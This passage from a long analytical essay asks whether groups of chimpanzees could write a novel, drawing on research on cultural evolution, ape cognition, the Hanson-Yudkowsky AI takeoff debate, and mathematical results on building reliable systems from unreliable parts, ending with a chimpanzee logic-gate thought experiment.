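Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, tested the effect of group size with a computer game. People played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then practised over repeated rounds in which they could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to maintain both skills. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe another experiment that began with a generation of experts. When later learners had fewer people to copy, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level. These experiments show that the mechanism can work over a short period on tasks the experimenters chose, but not how much of human history it explains.

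Henrich's real-world case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians numbered perhaps four thousand and had about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in recent ones, and the islanders had largely given up eating fish several thousand years before Europeans arrived. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to preserve difficult skills.

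Other researchers dispute this. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) criticises both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological evidence for them. The Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because other food gave them more for the same effort. Nobody knows how many people lived on the island when each skill disappeared, so Tasmania is better treated as an illustration of Henrich's model than as a test of it. Muthukrishna and Henrich also cite a study of Pacific islands in which larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones, but other differences between the islands could contribute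 to this correlation.

Individual brains matter even in experiments designed to study the collective brain. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used a computer task with human players and learning bots to separate the effects of reasoning, copying and population structure. Groups made objects that were more complex than any isolated individual could make in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected. But the players' reasoning was also important in producing new designs.

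### How deaf children in Nicaragua made a language

To separate the effect of inheritance from the effect of the brain, we would need a group of humans who had no language to inherit. One well-documented case comes close. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. They grew up among hearing relatives and communicated with home-made gestures. Then a special school opened in Managua, followed by a vocational school, and within a few years the two had several hundred deaf pupils. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading and Spanish, with little success. Meanwhile, the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the school buses, and younger children who arrived later turned the result into a language with its own grammar.

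In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) measured part of this change. They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three successive age groups, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. The Spanish speakers described it with gestures that combined the rolling and the descent in a single movement. The oldest signers mostly did the same. The younger signers more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Using separate signs resembles the event less but is much more like language, because a signer can reuse each sign in a different sentence.

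The language also seems to have changed how its users thought about other people. In 2009 Pyers and Senghas reported that older signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than younger ones at predicting what a mistaken person would do. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better when tested again. A novelist needs this ability for nearly every character, and in these signers it apparently depended partly on what other people had added to the language.

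The Nicaraguan case supports Muthukrishna and Henrich, since isolated deaf children had not produced anything comparable at home. But it also shows how much ordinary human children bring to a group. A few hundred of them made a language within about two decades, with no adult signers to teach them. The signing chimpanzees who taught Loulis started with signs that humans had already invented, but no grammar developed from them. The children did have some help from living among hearing people whose gestures and behaviour had been shaped by language, but this did not give them a grammar for signing.

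### Can a chimpanzee use human culture?

Attempts to raise chimpanzees in human homes suggest that exposure to human culture is not enough to produce a novelist. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Over nine months she was ahead of him in some physical skills, but she never learned to say a word. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki from infancy, and after years of training she could say about four words, none of them clearly. Speech was an unfair test because apes have poor control over their voices, but no ape that has used signs or keyboards instead has told anything like a story.

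One objection is that humans built human culture for humans, and a culture that had adapted to chimpanzees might suit them better. Muthukrishna and Henrich mention experiments in which artificial languages became easier to learn as they passed from one set of learners to the next, and human languages have had thousands of generations to adapt to the minds of human children. A culture adapted to chimpanzees is possible, but somebody would have to start it, and it would need to become rich enough for a novel.

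Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared very young children with apes more directly. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden food or judging quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The average percentages of correct responses included these:

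| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start out with special skills for learning from others, rather than more of every kind of intelligence, and that culture then supplies much of the rest. They expected that a child raised outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. This is close to the collective-brain view, except that the difference between the species appears very early and in exactly the abilities needed to use culture.

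There are several reasons not to rely too much on these scores. The test of learning from a demonstration had only three trials, and the demonstrator was a human. At the peanut machine in Zambia, chimpanzees learned from each other, though some needed to watch many times. The children had also been using language for about a year. The children did better than the chimpanzees on some physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, so Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might have a broader ability to understand things they cannot see, including other people's thoughts.

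In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. This suggests that the tests are fairly coarse and that equal scores don't show that two species are equally clever. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also used children aged two and a half and chimpanzees averaging ten years old. Children's brains still have a lot of growing to do, so the equal physical scores don't show that adult humans without culture would be no better than chimpanzees.

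In Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, culture depends on able individuals and then makes them more able. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart", but he is comparing people with other people. When he and Henrich simulated the evolution of brains and culture, runaway cultural growth appeared only under a narrow set of conditions. It required accurate copying, and was more likely when the ancestors were already good at learning things by themselves.

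### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing and brain design

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several years about which of these matters more. Their main question was whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and they used the human lead over chimpanzees as a precedent. In a 2008 exchange under *How is this not a surface analogy?*, Hanson wrote that early humans' improvements in brain design could not pass to chimpanzees because the two species did not interbreed, whereas humans can copy each other's innovations, which limits the first innovator's lead. Yudkowsky replied that a better brain is not like a better tool, because a human could not simply start using a better cortical algorithm, even if AIs traded improvements with each other.

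Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in June 2011. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky said that humans and chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas, and that the five million years or so since they separated were too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet he argued that this small difference left chimpanzees unable to compete with us at all, since they don't do better than us in any branch of science. He also said that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, and neither could a billion squirrels. In his view, enlarging a single brain does far more than letting separate brains talk to each other. He gave the example of Kanzi, an ape whom he called a chimpanzee, who learned a remarkable amount from growing up among humans but still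 did not become a scientist.

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, answered that the key human advantage was building up insights through culture. Language made culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. He thought culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, and then takes off, so explaining human dominance does not require a great advantage in brain design. To explain why chimpanzees do not hold even simple jobs, he pointed out that people have domesticated very few species and that most animals refuse orders they could understand.

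Both sides' comparisons have problems. The one human who beats four chimpanzees has a language and a lifetime of teaching, so the contest does not isolate the effect of the brain. Humans also did no science for most of their history. But Hanson's point about domestication does not explain why Kanzi and Nim, who communicated willingly with people, still produced mostly short requests. A small improvement in the ability to learn language might have been enough to set off the cultural growth Hanson describes. In that case, Yudkowsky would be right that a modest change in the brain mattered enormously, and Hanson would be right that most of the resulting power came from sharing.

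Both views predict that chimpanzee groups would fail to write a novel, but they differ on what that failure implies about minds above the human level. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, sides largely with Hanson and argues that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one: humans have symbolic language and cumulative technology, and chimpanzees have neither. No later mind can take those steps for the first time again. If he is right, the gap between a superintelligence and a human would not be analogous to the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. But his argument rules out only a repeat of these two steps. There could be another step of similar importance that nobody has thought of, and we might not be good at noticing what we lack.

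### What isolated bands show

Bostrom's isolated hunter-gatherer bands do not settle the matter, because they too inherit a culture. Katja Grace, who led the online reading group behind *Superintelligence 5*, noted that Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the example is hard to interpret. She added that if humans were merely very good at accumulating knowledge from each other, it is unclear why such bands should be less capable than they are. Both explanations therefore predict the same thing. She asked whether there was better evidence, such as chimpanzees' performance on intellectual tasks.

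Explorers are the reverse test, because they had modern brains but lacked the knowledge that local people had inherited. Muthukrishna and Henrich say many explorers failed to survive in unfamiliar places without this knowledge. In 1861, for example, Robert Burke and William Wills died near Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a local fern, but they probably did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. Their intelligence did not make up for their lack of local experience, but they could have learned from the Yandruwandha if they had stayed with them, and learning from others is a large part of what a human brain is good for.

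### If the apes have six million years

All of this keeps the brains roughly as they are, but in a changing population they can evolve. The ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees and bonobos lived about six million years ago, according to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*. It was an ape, and there is no reason to think it had a language. So we know from our own history that a population of apes without language can eventually produce a novel, even without knowing how it happened or how likely it was.

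It is much harder to say whether today's chimpanzees would do the same. Their lineage has had the same six million years and has not. We also can't estimate the odds from the human case, because only a lineage that succeeded could ask the question. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a more optimistic argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes might make them much better at these things. If so, a population under different selection pressures might improve quickly by evolutionary standards. This is a reason to think the gap could close, but it doesn't show that it would.

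None of this refutes the claim about agents of fixed ability. Over something like 240,000 generations (at 25 years each), evolution produced novelists by replacing the ancestral apes with animals that had different brains, not by organising the apes better. The apes contributed descendants, and even calling this indirect reach is generous, because no ape was trying to build a writer.

But anyone who makes the claim about fixed ability has to say what stays fixed. No generation of apes suddenly gave birth to humans, and every child was about as able as its parents, so the name of a species does not mark a boundary in ability. If everything the members know stays fixed, the claim is true of humans as well. A human band 20,000 years ago could not have written a novel with the skills it had, however many similar bands joined it. This version of the claim is too easy to satisfy, because it rules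 out the kind of learning by which humans eventually came to write novels.

A more interesting version keeps the members' biological inheritance fixed and lets their culture develop for as long as it can. Humans pass that test, since a baby from 20,000 years ago could presumably learn to read and write if it grew up today. Chimpanzee babies have grown up in human homes, and none has come close to learning to read and write.

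## Can large numbers make up for low ability?

Even if growing up among humans doesn't teach a chimpanzee to read, a very large number of chimpanzees might do together what none can do alone. Mathematicians and engineers know several ways to get a strong result from weak contributors, and some work very well, so a group can be much better than its members. But each method works only under certain conditions, and chimpanzees would have to meet those conditions when the task is writing.

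### Random typing

The crudest method, typing at random, needs no ability. According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random for ever will almost surely type any text you choose, including the complete works of Shakespeare. This is because, if the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, however small, the chance that they all fail shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

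Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what a limited number of chimpanzees could type at random in a limited time. They imagined each chimpanzee at a keyboard with 30 keys, pressing one key a second, nonstop, for a working life of a billion seconds (just over 30 years). The population stays at 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which they put at 10^100 years from now. One chimpanzee has about a 5 per cent chance of typing "bananas" before it dies. Together, all the chimpanzees that ever type would almost certainly produce the 23 characters of "I chimp, therefore I am". Their chance of producing *Planet of the Apes*, a novel of about 83,000 words, is roughly 6 in 10^698,714.

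Adding chimpanzees helps so little here because every extra character multiplies the number of possible texts by 30, so it takes 30 times as many chimpanzees to produce a text one character longer. On these assumptions the chimpanzees press about 6 × 10^112 keys in all, enough to expect one particular text of about 76 characters, or roughly a line of print. Increasing their number from 200,000 to 10^80, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, would lengthen that text by only about 50 characters.

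Accepting any novel, instead of demanding a particular one, makes no practical difference to the chance of typing one at random. A keyboard with 30 keys can produce about 10^738,561 different texts of 500,000 characters, the length of an ordinary novel. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit of information per letter, which implies something like 10^150,000 sensible English texts of that length. Even if every one of those counted as a novel, only about one in 10^588,000 of the possible texts would qualify.

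Real animals would probably do worse, because they don't press all the keys equally often. In 2002, a group from Plymouth University left a keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo for a month, and the macaques produced five pages that were mostly the letter S.

### A selector that keeps the good parts

Random attempts succeed far sooner if a selector recognises the good ones and keeps them. Suppose a person has the text of a 500,000-character novel and watches a chimpanzee type at random. Whenever the chimpanzee types the next correct character, the person keeps it. Each character takes 30 keystrokes on average, so the whole novel takes about 15 million. At one keystroke a second, a single chimpanzee would finish in 174 days.

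The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same point in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*. His computer program began with 28 random characters, copied them repeatedly with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy was closest to the line. It produced the line in a few dozen generations, although the odds against typing it at random in one attempt are about 10^40 to one.

It matters a great deal how small a piece the selector can judge. If the selector recognises only correct pieces of *b* characters, a text of *L* characters typed on *K* keys takes about *L* × *K*^*b* keystrokes. With five-character pieces the novel would take about 12 trillion, which 200,000 chimpanzees could type in about two years. With nine-character pieces they would need about 1.6 million years. ZME Science describes a computer simulation that produced parts of Shakespeare's works in 45 days by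 this kind of "cheating", since its software spotted and kept correct groups of nine characters. (Simulated monkeys type much faster than real ones.)

In these examples the selector supplies the ability. Dice could replace the chimpanzee and still produce the novel, as long as the person selecting the letters had the text. A person with good taste but no text, judging one letter at a time, would have to decide at every keystroke whether a good story could continue that way, and somebody who can do that is already writing the book. If the person waits for whole sentences to judge, random typing will never produce them.

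Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, though, and many people who enjoy novels could not write one. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives a formula for how much an imperfect checker helps. If a checker accepts a good answer with probability β and a bad one with probability α, the odds that an accepted answer is good are β/α times the odds before the check. Suppose a solver is right 55 per cent of the time and each checker is four times as likely to accept a good answer as a bad one. An answer that passes five independent checks is then more than 99.9 per cent likely to be right. Fifteen such checks would give the same reliability even if only one attempt in a million were good, but with β at 0.8, it would take about 28 million attempts to get one accepted answer.

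So a group can reliably pick out rare good ideas if its members can tell better from worse, even if they aren't very good at it. But if a checker is equally likely to accept good and bad work, β/α is 1 and checking achieves nothing, however many checkers there are. Further checks also add nothing if they all use the same evidence. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees can tell a good paragraph from a bad one at all.

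Natural selection has no distant target, which is why Dawkins warned that his program, which had one, was misleading. Natural selection keeps only what helps at each step. A few correct words of a novel would not help a chimpanzee survive, so natural selection would not keep them.

### Many independent tries

Between blind typing and a selector that knows the text lies the ordinary hope that somebody in a large group will have the right idea. If each of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

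1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is exactly zero, the chance of success is zero for every *k*. If *p* is one in a million, about 693,000 tries give an even chance of success and about 3 million give a 95 per cent chance. In practice, *p* might as well be zero if it is so small that no realistic number of tries would make success likely.

A few dozen failures at the peanut machine in Zambia proved little, and even a very large number would not prove that *p* is zero. If each of 200,000 chimpanzees had a one in 67,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that they would all fail would still be about 5 per cent.

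Most big achievements also need many discoveries, so it matters whether the group keeps each one. Suppose a task requires ten discoveries and each try at one of them succeeds with probability 1 in 200. An individual that had to make all ten in a row would succeed about once in 10^23 tries. A group that keeps every discovery and builds on it needs only about 2,000 tries. Cumulative culture is the selector here, with good memory and faithful copying in place of the person who knows the text.

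### Voting

A group that can't recognise a good answer might still choose one by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*, and the majority decides. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below one half.

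The table gives the percentage of questions that the majority gets right:

| Voters | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 60 | 75.3 | 97.9 |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 40 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| Each right 60% of the time, but all misled by the same evidence on one question in five | 60 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

In the last row, each voter is right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, and 20 per cent of the time on the fifth, where something misleads everybody. Each voter's average is still 60 per cent, but adding voters never raises the group's accuracy above 80 per cent, because a large group gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong.

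Shared errors of this kind are normal. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all rely on the same evidence, so their votes are not independent as Condorcet's theorem requires. If the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a similar result, that one highly influential source limits a group's accuracy however large the group is. Aksu shows how quickly extra voters can stop helping. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, the vote shares in a committee of a thousand vary about as much as those of ten independent voters. Variety among the members is one remedy, and Lu Hong and Scott Page make an even stronger claim for it in a theorem. AI developers also face the problem of shared errors when they take a vote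 over many answers from one model.

The condition on ability is less demanding than it looks. The voters needn't be equally good. If they are independent, it is generally enough for their average chance of being right to exceed one half. A group that is usually wrong is useful too, as long as somebody knows this and does the opposite. A group whose votes have no connection with the truth is no help. But *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that we can't presume voters are competent enough for the theorem to apply. We have even less reason to presume it of chimpanzees choosing between two endings for a chapter.

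Voting also works with more than two options, such as the keys on a keyboard. Suppose that each chimpanzee has a 4 per cent chance of pressing the right key at every place in a 500,000-character novel, compared with 3.3 per cent by pure chance, and that the other 29 keys are equally likely. The key with the most votes is chosen at each place. By Aksu's formula for votes among several options, about 890,000 independent chimpanzees would have at least a 99 per cent chance of getting every character right. That is between four and five times the number Woodcock and Falletta assume to be alive. If the chimpanzees had no tendency towards the right key, even 10^80 of them couldn't type two lines to order.

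So large numbers can make up for very low ability, provided it isn't zero. But the chimpanzees would need the slight tendency at all 500,000 places, and always towards the same book. If they leaned towards different stories, their votes would scatter and the winning letters would not spell anything. It is hard to see where a common tendency could come from unless someone had already written the book and taught it to them.

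### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A novel takes a long series of decisions, which unreliable workers handle especially badly. If a job fails whenever any of its thousand steps goes wrong, and each step goes right 99 per cent of the time, the job succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. Splitting up the work does not help by itself. Aksu considers a job split into three parts, where each part is right 55 per cent of the time and whoever combines them does so correctly 90 per cent of the time. The whole job succeeds 15 per cent of the time. If each part is itself split into three in the same way, the success rate falls to 0.3 per cent.

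von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to get round this. His components handle yes-or-no signals, and each has a probability ε of giving the wrong output. In a simple network, errors build up from step to step, and the final answer can never be more reliable than the last component. So he built three copies of the network and fed their outputs into a majority component, which gives whichever answer at least two of the three agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies err independently, the new probability of error is at most

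ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the components fail 1 per cent of the time and the original network is wrong 10 per cent of the time, repeating the procedure reduces the error to 3.7 per cent, then 1.4, and eventually to just above 1 per cent. If the components fail 20 per cent of the time, the same procedure increases the error from 10 per cent to 22, then 27, and eventually towards 50, where the output carries no information about the right answer. The threshold between these two outcomes is a component failure rate of one in six.

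Von Neumann worked out that tripling everything at each step of a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10^76 times as many components. He proposed instead to carry every signal on a large bundle of lines. If at least 93 per cent of the lines are on, the bundle counts as yes, and if at most 7 per cent are on, it counts as no. After each operation, extra components correct any drift by bringing the bundle closer to all on or all off. With components that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion. For the tasks he considered, including a rough model of the human nervous system, about 20,000 lines were enough.

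His own constructions needed components that fail less than about 1 per cent of the time, but later researchers worked out how much error is tolerable. For tree-shaped networks, in which each component feeds only one other, Hajek and Weller proved that the limit for three-input components is exactly one failure in six. Evans and Pippenger showed that NAND gates, which take two signals and give "no" only if both are "yes", can compute anything if they fail less than (3 − √7)/4 of the time, or about 8.9 per cent. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other two-input gates do better in tree-shaped networks, and conjectured that the limit holds for other networks too. Five-input majority gates tolerate failures up to about 23 per cent of the time, according to a formula in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*,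 by Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023). As the number of inputs grows, the limit approaches one half.

Of these results, this one is the most damaging to a general version of the claim about chimpanzees. A NAND gate can't add two numbers or store a word, but a large enough network of them can carry out any computation that a computer can, even if each gate regularly makes mistakes. Anyone who says that low ability can never add up to high ability has to explain why this isn't a counterexample.

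One answer is that the parts don't work out how they should be connected. In von Neumann's procedure, a designer first plans a network for the task as if its components were perfect, then protects it against errors. So his result applies to a group that someone has arranged, and using it to produce a novel would take someone who already knew how to turn the writing into simple logical steps.

The errors must also be independent, or nearly so. His design shuffles the lines of a bundle between stages, because otherwise the machine can repeat an old mistake indefinitely. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a component always fails with the same probability, whatever its inputs and history. This would be a serious problem with living components, which get tired and copy their neighbours.

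### Turning weak learners into strong ones

Von Neumann's parts have fixed jobs, but weak members that learn might need less of the plan. In machine learning, a weak learner is a method that finds rules only slightly better than guessing. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) recounts that Kearns and Valiant asked whether a strong learner, which can reach any accuracy we like, could learn everything a weak learner can. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could, by constructing the first "boosting" algorithm.

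Suppose the task is to sort pages into those that come from novels and those that don't, using labelled examples. Schapire's method trains one rule on ordinary examples. It trains a second on examples selected so that the first rule gets exactly half of them right, which means the second has to learn something different. It trains a third on examples where the first two disagree, and the three rules vote. If each rule is wrong with probability at most *a* on the kind of examples it was trained on, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³.

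This is the same expression as in von Neumann's formula, but it doesn't require the rules to make independent mistakes. The method makes their mistakes differ by choosing what each rule learns from. It can then treat the three rules as one improved rule and repeat the procedure. If the simple rules are wrong 40 per cent of the time, six levels of this procedure, using 729 rules in all, reduce the error to about 0.24 per cent.

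Boosting depends on a strict definition of a weak learner. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) defines it as one whose error is at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed advantage γ over guessing, under every possible weighting of the examples. Later boosting methods such as AdaBoost increase the weight of the examples that earlier rules got wrong, so the learner soon faces mainly hard cases. A learner that tells novels from random typing by looking for spaces would do very well at first. Once the weight had shifted to well-spelt nonsense and pages of real novels, it would do no better than guessing, and boosting would stop working.

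"Slightly better than chance" therefore means slightly better even on the hardest cases. For problems with two possible answers, *Of Dice and Games* (2024) proves that any guarantee about a learner's errors is either strong enough for boosting to make those errors arbitrarily rare or so weak that random guessing would satisfy it.

Boosting also needs the learners to work one after another, because each has to concentrate on the earlier ones' mistakes. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) shows that replacing many successive rounds with a few rounds of simultaneous work takes exponentially more total work, so a million learners working at once are a poor substitute for a few hundred working in turn. Someone also still has to supply the correct answers, choose the examples and count the votes.

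### What chimpanzees would need for each method

Aksu argues that methods like these get their reliability from information that the members or the checkers already have, and that no way of organising solvers beats a single one when averaged over all conceivable problems. This fits most of the examples above, where the information about the novel came from a person with the text, a shared tendency towards the right letter, or the designer of a network. The argument is less decisive for writing in general, since a novel has no single right answer and randomness can produce new ideas. But someone or something must still select among the random ideas, which requires some way of telling a story from nonsense.

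| Method | What it needs | Do chimpanzees meet this for a novel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random typing | Enough attempts to cover a fair share of the possible texts | No, and no realistic number of them could |
| Generating and selecting | A selector that can judge small pieces | Only if someone else does the selecting, and that person is then in effect the author |
| Many independent tries | A chance of success that isn't vanishingly small, and a group that keeps what it finds | Possibly for some single skills, but nobody has seen it for the language and storytelling a novel needs |
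| Voting | A tendency towards the right answer, with errors that are not widely shared | There is no evidence that they have such a tendency for text |
| Von Neumann's networks | Simple operations done with few enough errors, mostly independent, and a design for the whole task | Nobody has tested the operations, and the design would have to come from outside |
| Boosting | Learners that beat chance even on the hardest cases, correct answers to learn from, and many successive rounds | Nobody has tested this, and someone else would have to supply the answers |

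## Could chimpanzees be arranged as the working parts of a writing machine?

Several of those methods fail for chimpanzees because someone else would have to supply the design. The arranged reading of the claim allows a more capable designer, so one working design would refute it.

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, none of which can write a sentence or follow a plot. Each neuron receives signals from others and either fires or stays silent, yet a person can write a novel. So a system can sometimes write even if none of its parts can.

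A defender of the claim may reply that it is about agents, and a neuron isn't an agent because it doesn't choose anything. That is fair, but chimpanzees can respond to signals too. If the pattern of signals in a brain is what matters, rather than the cells that pass them on, a designer could in principle replace each cell with a chimpanzee. Real neurons are complicated, though, so the argument is easier to check with a simpler part.

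### An adding machine with five chimpanzees

Since a network of NAND gates can carry out any computation, the simpler part could be a chimpanzee that does the job of one gate. Imagine it in a booth with two lamps and a lever. Whenever a bell rings, it has to pull the lever unless both lamps are lit. A pull lights lamps in other booths. Five chimpanzees can then add two one-digit binary numbers:

- Chimpanzee 1 sees the two digits.
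- Chimpanzee 2 sees the first digit and the signal from chimpanzee 1.
- Chimpanzee 3 sees the second digit and the signal from chimpanzee 1.
- Chimpanzee 4 sees the signals from 2 and 3, and its lever gives the last digit of the answer.
- Chimpanzee 5 sees the signal from chimpanzee 1 on both lamps, and its lever gives the digit to carry.

In the table, 1 means a lit lamp or a pulled lever, and 0 means a dark lamp or an untouched lever.

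| First digit | Second digit | Chimp 1 | Chimp 2 | Chimp 3 | Chimp 4 (last digit) | Chimp 5 (carry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, one plus one is 10, which is two in binary. The answer settles after three rings of the bell, and none of the five chimpanzees needs to know what a number is. A column that must also add a carried digit needs nine chimpanzees, so fewer than a hundred can add two ten-digit binary numbers.

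A computer also needs a memory. Chorost (2015), in *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?*, argues that physically separate creatures can't provide one. Language needs a large store that lasts and is easy to change, he says, whereas an ant colony's scent trails vanish once the ants disperse. (He goes on to imagine an alien species whose larvae touch through the walls of a honeycomb and work like the connections in a brain.)

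Chorost is writing about colonies that evolve without a designer, but a designer could store one yes-or-no fact with two chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee's lever controls a lamp in the other's booth, and a second lamp in each booth, controlled from outside, normally stays lit. If one chimpanzee is pulling at every bell, the other sees two lit lamps and doesn't pull. This leaves the first with a dark lamp, so it keeps pulling. The pattern lasts until somebody briefly switches off the idle chimpanzee's outside lamp, and then the two swap roles.

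The rest is a matter of scale. Churchland and Churchland state in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that a computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any function that follows rules. They add that nobody at the time knew the function behind a person's behaviour. The argument requires only some program that writes novels, not that function, and language models (the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT) already write prose.

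Nobody has trained a chimpanzee as a logic gate, but the rule it would have to learn is simple. Rats and honeybees have learned to respond to either of two signals but not to both together, which is most of what a NAND gate does. In the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide a missile by pecking at an image of its target, though the armed forces never used them.

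Rewarding the chimpanzees might be harder than teaching them. A device that rewarded only correct pulls would have to work out the right answer every time, so it would itself be a NAND gate and the chimpanzee would be unnecessary. The trainers could instead occasionally set the lamps themselves and reward correct pulls, provided the chimpanzee couldn't tell these tests from real work.

### How long would the novel take?

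That depends on the program. The following estimate is a rough calculation from assumed figures, not a published result:

- The program is a language model that contains ten billion numbers and writes one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each word-piece it does about one multiplication and one addition per number. At roughly a thousand gate operations for each such pair, that makes 10^13 operations per word-piece.
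- The novel has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 word-pieces.
- A million chimpanzees each do one operation a second, day and night, without mistakes, and no chimpanzee ever has to wait for another.
- Looking up a number in the memory takes no time.

The novel then needs 1.3 × 10^18 operations and takes about 41,000 years. The machine produces one word-piece every 116 days, so a sentence of twenty word-pieces takes more than six years. If each chimpanzee works for 30 years, the trainers will need more than 1,300 successive teams, each five times as large as the living population that Woodcock and Falletta assumed.

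Most of these assumptions are generous. If pairs of chimpanzees stored the program's numbers, at eight binary digits per number, the memory alone would require 160 billion animals, so the designer would have to use something like pegboards instead. A model of this size might also fail to keep a long story coherent, and one a hundred times larger would take about four million years. Correcting errors with von Neumann's bundles of 20,000 lines would increase the original 41,000 years to more than 800 million.

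Extra chimpanzees would shorten the job only up to a point, because some gates depend on the results of others. If the longest chain of gates for each word-piece is 100,000 steps, no number of chimpanzees could finish in less than about 410 years.

If a language model cannot write a proper novel, the chimpanzees could imitate a novelist's brain instead. A brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons. If each connection carries one signal a second and each signal takes only one gate operation, a million chimpanzees would need about three years to imitate one second of thought and about a hundred million years to imitate a year of writing.

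These figures are absurdly large, but they are far smaller than those for random typing, which takes more than 10^112 keystrokes to produce a single line of print. The machine produces a whole book with around 10^18 lever pulls. The chimpanzees are equally clever in both cases, so the machine's design accounts for the entire difference.

*The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a Soviet short story, describes a small machine of this kind with people as its parts. A professor seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and has them pass binary numbers to their neighbours for several hours according to fixed rules. The next day he tells them that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. The narrator handled about 80 numbers, so if the others did the same, the group carried out roughly 100,000 steps to translate a ten-word sentence. One bored student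 left early, and the last word of the translation came out as nonsense. A mistake in a real machine might do more damage, because an early one can spoil everything that depends on it.

### Following a procedure and finding one

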